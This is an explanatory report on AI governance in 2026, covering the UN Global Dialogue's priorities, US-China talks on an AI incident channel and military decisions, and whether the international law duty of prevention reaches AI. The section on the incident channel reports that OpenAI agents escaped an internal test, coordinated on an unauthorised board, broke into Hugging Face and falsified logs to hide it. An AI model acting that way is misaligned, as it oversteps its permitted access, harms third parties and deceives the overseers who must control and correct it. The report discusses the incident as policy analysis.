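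Safety came later in the timetable than opportunities and divides but got 50% more time. The sessions on opportunities and divides ran in parallel for two hours on the afternoon of 6 July, and those on safety and human rights ran in parallel for three hours the next morning. A small delegation had to choose between safety and human rights or divide its people between them. Ministers and other speakers also had four and a half hours of general debate under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all".

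### What the consultation found

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helped run the Dialogue. The ITU published no figures with this claim and did not explain how the priorities were ranked.

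The form let respondents select up to four of the seven themes and did not ask them to rank their choices, so the UN probably counted how many respondents in each group selected each theme. If so, a theme that came "first" was the one the most respondents selected, not necessarily the one they cared about most.

Counting this way can make a small difference look like a sharp split. Suppose that 80 out of 100 governments selected capacity-building and 78 selected safety, while among 100 civil society groups the numbers were reversed. Capacity-building would then rank first among governments and safety first among civil society groups, even though both groups supported each topic almost equally. The real gap may be much larger, but the published result does not rule out one this small.

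The question also asked which themes reflected a respondent's priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", which is different from asking what the world should deal with first. The OECD, for instance, said its selection reflected what it could contribute. A government with no frontier developers may think AI is dangerous and still select capacity-building, because its own work would make a difference there.

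*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more of them than any other group. Many of the organisations that chose safety are therefore likely to be in developing countries, although the UN would have to publish the answers by region and group to confirm this. The result should not be treated as a dispute between rich and poor regions. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) reports that stakeholders who met in Geneva just after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how the UN shapes its agenda and uses submissions.

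### The scientific panel and the Secretary-General

A week before the Dialogue, the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report that gave safety much more prominence than the programme did. According to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software task AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also pointed out that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

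The panel was also concerned about unequal power over AI. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries together have around 10 per cent. The panel concluded that the AI divide is about who can influence the technology's development as well as who can use it.

Its chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The report therefore supports action on both safety and inequality without ranking them. Governments could also ignore it fairly easily. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the Geneva discussion on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that the panel has no formal channel into the Dialogue's work.

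António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* lists them in that order, and IISD reports the same four. The UN's headline for the speech mentions safety, human rights and transparency but leaves out capacity.

The labels are a little misleading. Under safety, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks, but he spent longer on children and proposed a pledge for companies whose systems children can access. His red lines concerned human rights and the need for people to make important decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but did not include a limit on how capable a system may become. He used transparency mainly to mean that companies should disclose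 how much energy, water and land their data centres use.

Capacity came third but had the most practical support. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a new network to share skills and knowledge, and Guterres was about to recommend a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He announced no comparable body or fund for testing frontier systems. He listed safety first, but judging by institutions and money, capacity was probably his higher priority.

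### What governments could agree on

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), the summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, if governments weigh the opportunities against the risks; the divides between countries; human rights, particularly the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation.

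None of the four is about the safety of frontier systems. The summary is also most definite about capacity, calling investment, cooperation and access to technology "essential". CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The areas of convergence include no such ban.

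This does not prove that governments thought frontier safety unimportant, because a list of agreements leaves out whatever remains in dispute, including issues that some participants care about intensely. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder. Nearly every government can support more training for officials, whereas a common test for frontier models would affect a few powerful companies and the states that host them.

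The governments' own statements are better evidence of what they wanted. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, finds frequent calls to coordinate regulation but very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The scholars thought universal access was the recurring theme that could produce commitments. Some governments passed over other subjects besides frontier safety, as the scholars also found no mention of human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries.

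Wealthy governments did not consistently put safety first either, so developing countries cannot be the only reason that frontier safety gets limited attention. The United States took part at the working level, and its representative, Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom and called for an independent scientific baseline. Three weeks earlier, the leaders of the G7, a smaller and richer group, had adopted nine declarations at their summit in France. They made detailed commitments on children's safety online, but their other talks on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing incident reports.

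### The case for putting access first

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said in a UN News interview republished by allAfrica that developing countries' main worry is that AI is moving so fast they may be unable to recover if they fall behind. Some still lack basic connections, and the ITU counts 2.2 billion people offline. A health ministry without reliable internet gains little from a promise that companies will test their next model more carefully.

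Some groups also argue from fairness. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm. This principle, familiar from climate negotiations, holds that all states share responsibility for a problem but some must do more about it. The forum says that developing countries have borne most of the burden of an extractive digital economy. In its submission, the Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) wants the Dialogue to help set up financing for capacity-building, with a way to track the money and a plan for how each country will use it.

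These are good reasons to treat access as urgent, but weaker reasons to deal with it before safety, since a government can need electricity, computers and protection from dangerous systems at the same time. The strongest part of the case is that a lost opportunity may be permanent. If the countries and companies that lead today can use AI to stay ahead, others could lose much more than five years of growth from a five-year delay.

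### The case for putting safety first

Safety advocates also argue that the harm from AI could be irreversible. Bengio told UN News that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. A catastrophe could hit countries that had no part in building the system, and no later agreement could undo it. A country that falls behind would have a better chance of recovering, even if Tammsaar is right that it might not.

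The comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Bengio's statement that nobody can rule it out does not include a probability. A government that thinks the risk is tiny may reasonably spend its limited money and diplomatic effort on clinics and schools, but it has much less reason to put off AI safety if it thinks the risk is even a few per cent.

Moving safety to the top of the UN's programme would not by itself reduce the danger, because the Dialogue cannot bind anyone and most of the governments there have no frontier developers to regulate. At a two-day meeting, discussing access first would delay the safety discussion only until the next morning. Safety advocates have a stronger case where governments control frontier development or must decide which measures take effect first, because companies could build a dangerous system while those governments wait for an agreement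 on access.

### Is more access always good?

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, question the assumption behind the first view. Writing for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition concerned with human rights in technology, they criticise the UN for treating more access to AI as desirable in itself. They think the order of the themes reflects this belief, and that the belief draws attention away from who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads and from whether AI projects help development at all.

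The criticism is fair when officials measure success by the number of people using AI. If a welfare agency buys a system that wrongly rejects applicants, wider access to AI has made those applicants worse off. The criticism applies less well to the co-chairs' summary, which calls for capacity as well as access and mentions risks in its first area of convergence. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also highlights the summary's focus on helping developing countries shape and govern AI.

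Aneja and Gupta want the UN to identify which companies and governments are responsible for harm, and to build binding duties around harms that researchers have already documented. They argue that another round of discussion will not achieve this, whatever comes first on the agenda. They do not conclude that the UN should concentrate on the most extreme risks. They overstate the "absence" of the United States, since an American official did speak.

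### Can the two aims support each other?

Tammsaar told the opening session that people can get the full benefits of AI only if it is safe, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, a machine-generated transcript. Guterres argued that when countries agree on how to test systems, safety spreads along with the technology. Both statements are plausible for ordinary uses of AI, because a hospital is unlikely to keep using a diagnostic tool that often makes mistakes.

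Help with oversight is the best practical example of work that serves both capacity-building and safety. According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Aneja told the Dialogue that the lack of oversight capacity is one of the least-discussed AI divides. The ITU adds that developing countries need help with evaluations, incident reporting and rules for buying AI. Paying to train evaluators in Nairobi or Dhaka would serve both aims and give those governments a more informed voice in any later treaty.

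Computing power is a harder case. A small national computing centre, paid for by an international fund, would help universities and start-ups without coming near the frontier. But it would probably still be large enough to need monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty. Governments could reconcile the two aims by letting inspectors monitor the centres they fund, but some governments would see this as another way for powerful states to supervise them.

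The aims also compete for officials' time and donors' money. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to help poorer governments and organisations take part in the talks. They also want independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release. A donor could pay for both but might well choose only the fund, because AI companies would not object to it.

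The claim of mutual support therefore holds for oversight and for the reliability of systems already in use. It does not settle whether to slow frontier development, because slowing it might delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. Governments that want the useful products soon would still have to decide how much delay to accept.

### Has a lower place led to weaker commitments?

The AI summits offer some evidence that widening the agenda weakened commitments on safety. In Seoul, governments planned to work on risk thresholds, but the Paris statement, issued after the organisers had widened the agenda, included no results from that work. However, Seoul's agenda was already wider than Bletchley's, and its safety commitments were more specific. Four meetings with different hosts and guests are also too few to separate the effect of the agenda from that of a new American government.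 Falling political interest in frontier safety seems more likely to have caused both safety's lower place on the agenda and the weaker language.

Child protection shows that a topic's place on the agenda can matter little. It was not one of the seven themes in the UN resolution, and the organisers did not devote any of the four main discussions to it. Even so, Guterres proposed a pledge on it, it appeared among the summary's areas of convergence, and the G7 made detailed commitments. Few governments want to oppose child protection in public, and the measures would not decide which country leads in AI.

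Countries have not made strong commitments on access either, despite its high place on the agenda. The summits and the Dialogue have produced networks, platforms and a proposal for a fund, but no state is obliged to pay for these. Promises on both access and safety are mostly voluntary, so an issue's place on the agenda seems to matter less than it would if countries had promised generous funding for access and only verbal support for safety.

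A standing institution seems to protect an issue better than a place on a summit agenda does. The international safety report that governments began at Bletchley was still being published in 2026, although the summits had changed subject. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue's current mandate provides for only one more session, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. The panel may therefore keep returning to frontier risks even if governments would rather discuss something else.

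That second session will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. The new co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit. Their task is to seek common understandings on priorities, which the first session did not have to do. If they gave the panel's findings a formal place in that work, governments would at least have to respond to the evidence on frontier risks, even if safety again came third.

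## What have the United States and China chosen to discuss first?

The United States and China have started with a channel through which each government would warn the other about dangerous events involving AI. They also plan to compare how they test advanced models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says their leaders have agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. Neither government has announced talks on limiting AI systems' capabilities or slowing their development.

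### Why these two states can set the order

The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If neither joined a treaty on large training runs, it would not cover most of the companies that matter, which is why MIRI's draft builds its coalition around the two countries. Other governments can make progress without them on skills, access and rules for using AI at home, but they will have to wait for limits on development if the United States and China leave those until last.

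The two governments could also write definitions that others later have to accept. In May 2026 Bessent said the United States would put its best practices and values into the AI rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted there would be talks if China were ahead.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that China and the United States needed to work together as leading AI powers (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In September he called the talks an "important pathway" but said the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two governments therefore disagree about whether other countries should help write the rules.

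### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after agreeing to them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. One difficulty, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, was that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

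Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

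Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. Officials held the first session in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The state news agency's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence.

Before Xi visited the White House later that week, Trump wrote that they would discuss AI at length but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. Xi instead said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

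The White House published the results late on 25 September. Its fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet did not define an incident.

Bessent described a fuller plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models ahead of release and of making sure that people stay in charge. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

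Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication on AI's safety risks. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November or published any results from one, so it is unclear whether officials have exchanged any testing practices.

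| Date and place | Result on AI | Main public basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official talks, with modest results | Both governments confirmed the meeting |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed by both presidents |
| May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to start new talks | Statements by both governments |
| 20 September 2026, New York | First session of the new talks | Chinese commerce ministry |
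| 24–25 September 2026, Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | More communication on safety risks | Chinese account of the meeting |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent |

### What to call the technology

Trump said again on 20 November that Xi likes the term "super intelligence", according to KJZZ. But Guo called the new arrangement the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" in September, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting also refers to artificial intelligence.

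Xi may have agreed to the term only as a courtesy to Trump, and Beijing may see no need to repeat it at home. The term could still cause trouble if officials write it into an agreement. A duty to report "SI incidents" might cover almost nothing today if the term is read strictly, but it might cover a fault in an ordinary chatbot if the term is read in the American sense.

In July, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The fact sheet gave the whole technology a new name but did not define the events that governments would have to report.

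### What would the incident channel have done in July?

Such a channel would have to handle incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

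*China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Chinese expert who warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This could have happened if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of AI agents break into it from American systems and hide the evidence. For a week after the attack ended, the US government could not have explained it, because OpenAI did not know the cause either. A channel that only carried warnings from the responsible side would have been useless during that week. The government under attack would also need a way to ask whether the agents belonged to the other side, and the other government would need a duty to find out.

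Triolo considers domestic reporting rules a first step. The rules would need a short deadline and would have to cover internal tests, since OpenAI's agents escaped from one. A company may prefer not to report an accident because doing so can bring lawsuits and embarrassment. Without a legal duty to report, each government would learn about accidents only when a company chose to admit them or a victim complained.

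The governments would then have to agree on which incidents they must notify each other about. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to computers in either country, which would include the July break-in. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in might not meet that standard, although it was a clear warning of what such agents can do.

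If the threshold for reporting incidents is too low, officials will receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, which would mean about one notice a day if every incident were reported. If the threshold is too high, the channel may go unused for years, and its staff will have no practice when they need it. A sensible compromise might have technical staff exchange routine notices and reserve urgent calls for the most serious cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

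Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel between the two governments is much better suited to accidents, because a government that has launched an attack will not report itself. It might also help with attacks by criminals or terrorists, whom both governments have reason to stop. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, and AI agents that nobody can control.

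Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to answer messages, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The failure of the Geneva channel is a reason to use career officials, who stay when a president leaves. Bessent, currently the most visible American official in the talks, is a political appointee whose department does not build or test frontier models.

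Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning might contain only the time of the incident, the systems affected and whether the agents were still active. Even that could reveal how capable an unreleased model is. If the warning also described the weakness the agents exploited, the receiving government could exploit the same weakness before engineers fixed it. The sender would therefore want to say as little as possible, while the receiver would want enough detail to rule out an attack.

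A channel between two governments also excludes other countries. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The arrangement announced in September would not require the United States to warn Australia about a similar incident.

### The unwritten promise on military decisions

The most ambitious result from Shenzhen, an agreement on military AI, has the weakest public record. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account contains only Xi's broader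 call to keep AI under human control.

Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would prohibit an air-defence system from firing at an incoming missile by itself, while a rule covering only major actions would probably allow it. "Involved" is vague too, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved but may not have time to check it.

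Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. The United States is also expanding its autonomous forces. On 30 September, its secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

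The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, which came from both presidents, was narrower than the new promise. It concerned one decision that leaders already expected to make themselves, so they gave up little by affirming it. The new promise could cover thousands of decisions during a war, and neither side could easily check whether the other kept it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. It recommends that the two countries identify red lines both could accept, and officials could do the same for other weapons.

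### What they left out

All the subjects the United States has chosen so far allow it to keep racing to develop more capable AI. An incident channel does not delay any training run. Exchanging testing practices could help each side understand the other's safety claims, but neither has promised to stop a model that fails a test. The military promise concerns how armies use AI, not how capable AI becomes.

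Trump has said why he does not want more. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reported that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

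This seems to conflict with the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day. The most likely explanation is that he objects to international bodies more than to a private arrangement with Xi. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That position could allow some shared testing standards, but would be hard to reconcile with a halt to the largest training runs, on which American companies are spending enormous sums.

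Bessent also argues that American companies must stay at the frontier because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Frudd quotes him saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from those models. The July break-in contradicts that claim, since the agents were OpenAI's. His argument may still hold for deliberate attacks, but it does not address accidents, which the incident channel is mainly meant to handle. A faster race could make accidents more likely if companies spend less time on containment.

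Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks support this reading. China has an obvious reason to resist any rule that would preserve the American lead. But it has not publicly proposed a limit that would bind both sides, and Xi's call for "human control" is broad enough to fit almost any policy.

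### A first step, or close to the last?

Several American specialists think a small start is worthwhile. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the easiest thing to achieve soon. Sisson thought later agreements could build on even a modest one in November.

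Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The Shenzhen announcements went further than September's, which is slight evidence against his view. But nobody has published a text for the guardrails or the military promise, so the announcements do not yet show that the two governments can agree on anything demanding.

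Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, thinks the two sides should build a shared vocabulary before they draw red lines. The undefined term "incident" and the dispute over "SI" support his view, since a government cannot report a breach of a rule if it reads the terms differently from the other side. But definitions can be as hard to negotiate as limits, because officials will argue over a definition as if it were a limit once they know it will decide which companies have to stop. It may therefore be easier to agree now on what counts as an incident and leave the definition of a forbidden system for later.

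The channel is probably worth having even if McGuire is right, because it requires little of either government and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The two governments would learn much less from it about whether they could agree on a slowdown, since neither gives up an advantage by using it. The ozone treaties grew from a similarly undemanding start, but more testing followed the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. A better sign of progress would be an agreement that required one side to give something up, such as a promise to delay the release of a model that had failed a test both governments accepted.

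### What it means that AI entered through trade talks

The first US-China dialogue on AI was, at least in form, a subsidiary part of trade talks. China's commerce ministry, rather than its foreign ministry or a technology agency, announced the dialogue and said officials had held it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The announcement came after a list of trade matters, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

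This arrangement has practical advantages. The trade officials were already in their eighth round of talks, so nobody had to create a new forum, and Bessent and He Lifeng had direct authority from their presidents. The two delegations were also better matched than those in Geneva. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the AI incident channel in the talks before the summit.

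The danger is that either side could make cooperation on safety depend on a trade concession. China could withhold incident reports until Washington eased a tariff, or the United States could offer better warnings in return for soybean purchases. No public evidence shows that either has done this. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and according to the same interview, the United States is still tightening its chip restrictions.

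Those restrictions are the most obvious material for issue linkage, because China wants advanced chips and the United States could offer some in return for limits on training that both sides could verify. But the United States has tightened the restrictions, with new rules on chips and remote access that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump says he would sell China only older chips, or none. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can already buy with a licence, so an offer of chips might also be worth less than it once was.

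Beijing may want the AI talks mainly for their effect on its wider relationship with Washington, as it did in 2024. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, says that Xi's aim in the 2026 summits was to keep talking and draw things out. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero sees a more specific aim of stopping further American export controls. China could be sincerely concerned about AI and still, for either reason, accept a long series of meetings that produced no limits.

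Handling AI through trade talks also exposes it to trade disputes. China has threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules, and the truce on tariffs and other trade restrictions has a deadline in January 2027. If the truce failed, Bessent and He might stop meeting just as suspicion between their governments was rising and a warning about an escaped AI agent would be most useful. The two governments could reduce that risk by giving the incident channel its own staff and promising in writing to keep it open during disputes.

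## Do general principles of international law already oblige states to act?

The incident channel between the United States and China gives other countries no right to a warning. General international law might give them one, because some of its rules bind states that never signed a treaty on the subject. Every state has a duty to prevent significant environmental harm beyond its borders. It is much less certain that this duty covers harm from AI, and no international court appears to have ruled on the question.

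### What a principle can do without a treaty

Besides treaties, international courts apply customary international law and general principles of law. A custom becomes binding when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. General principles, such as good faith, are those the community of nations recognises as law, and courts mostly use them to fill gaps in treaties and custom. Lawyers don't always distinguish between the two. For example, they often call prevention a principle, but courts apply it as custom.

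Scholars and negotiators turn to general principles of international law when there is no treaty because a government that would never ratify limits on its AI companies may have accepted a relevant duty long ago in another field. Governments are wary of this argument because it could commit them to something they never negotiated.

If a general principle is already binding law, a state that breaks it must stop and may have to pay for the damage. A principle can also guide the interpretation of a treaty, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider other rules that apply between the parties. If an AI treaty required "appropriate" testing, for example, a tribunal could ask what a careful state would have tested. But a principle used this way cannot replace the treaty's text. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate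 Body refused to let the precautionary principle override the normal reading of a trade agreement.

A principle usually has the least effect in a treaty's preamble, which helps readers interpret the treaty's duties but does not normally create any. The Montreal Protocol's preamble mentions precautionary measures, but governments' duty to reduce CFCs came from the schedule of cuts in its articles. A government could similarly accept a line about precaution in the preamble of an AI treaty and still reject every article that would apply it to a training run.

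### Where the prevention rule comes from

The prevention rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal found few international precedents, so it relied on decisions in disputes between American states. It ruled that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. In decisions of 1938 and 1941, it awarded compensation and imposed controls on the smelter, but did not close it.

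The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, used much broader language in 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. According to the judgment, a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Lawyers who argue for a general duty to prevent harm often start from this sentence because it is not limited to pollution.

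In its 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control, such as the high seas. Yet it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. If general rules did not clearly forbid every use of nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to implicitly ban building advanced AI.

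In the *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010, the Court explained what prevention requires in practice. Argentina had complained about mills that Uruguay authorised on the river between them. The Court said that a state must exercise due diligence by adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with some vigilance and supervising both public and private operators. It must also assess the likely effects of a risky project beforehand. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It declared the breach but ordered no further remedy, and the remaining mill kept operating.

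The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles in 2001 that require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm or at least minimise the risk. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* explains that this duty of due diligence requires a state to make its best efforts, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. A government that supervised an AI company properly could therefore avoid responsibility if one of the company's AI agents escaped.

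### What the climate opinion added

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ delivered an opinion on what states must do about climate change. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes that the opinion is not binding but gives authoritative guidance on existing law. The Court said that the prevention rule applies to climate change and is not limited to direct harm across a border. Several governments had argued that the rule did not apply because the harm is global and comes from many sources.

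Jutta Brunnée, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, thinks the decision settled a doubt left by earlier judgments, which had seemed to suggest that a state broke the rule only if harm followed (*The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The Court said that a state can break the rule by failing to act on a risk of significant harm, even if the harm never occurs. Another state needs to prove damage only if it wants compensation.

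This matters for any danger that people want to act on before it has been observed. The Court also said that the required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. A small chance of an enormous disaster could therefore require considerable care, although the Court gave no formula for weighing probability against seriousness.

The opinion also made precaution part of due diligence. A state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others contribute to the same danger. If the rule covered frontier AI, a government could not defend weak supervision by saying that its rival would build the same systems anyway.

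The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" largely because the scientific evidence of urgent and universal risk was indisputable. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is far more disputed. The Court also judges care partly by accepted international standards, and while climate change has decades of them, frontier AI has only a few voluntary promises, such as those made in Seoul. These promises could matter more if courts began to treat them as evidence of what a careful state would do.

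Due diligence also requires more of states with greater abilities, so it would require more of the United States and China than of a country with no frontier developers. Other countries could also complain about a breach that hadn't harmed them. The Court said that states owe all other states their duties to protect the climate, and Brunnée infers that the same is true of every duty to prevent environmental harm.

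The International Court of Justice's opinion was not about AI. The court considered only existing obligations, because a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". It also declined to decide whether any particular state had broken the law. Lawyers who rely on the opinion for AI have to show that the existing rule never applied only to the environment.

### Does the rule reach other kinds of harm?

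Governments have argued about this mainly in connection with cyberattacks. More than a dozen states, most of them European, have indicated that states must exercise due diligence over harmful cyber operations from their territory. Ireland calls this a rule in its own right, so a state that breaks it is legally responsible. Denmark goes further and says states must take "all reasonable measures" to prevent significant harm to other states' legally protected interests, a duty it does not confine to cyberspace.

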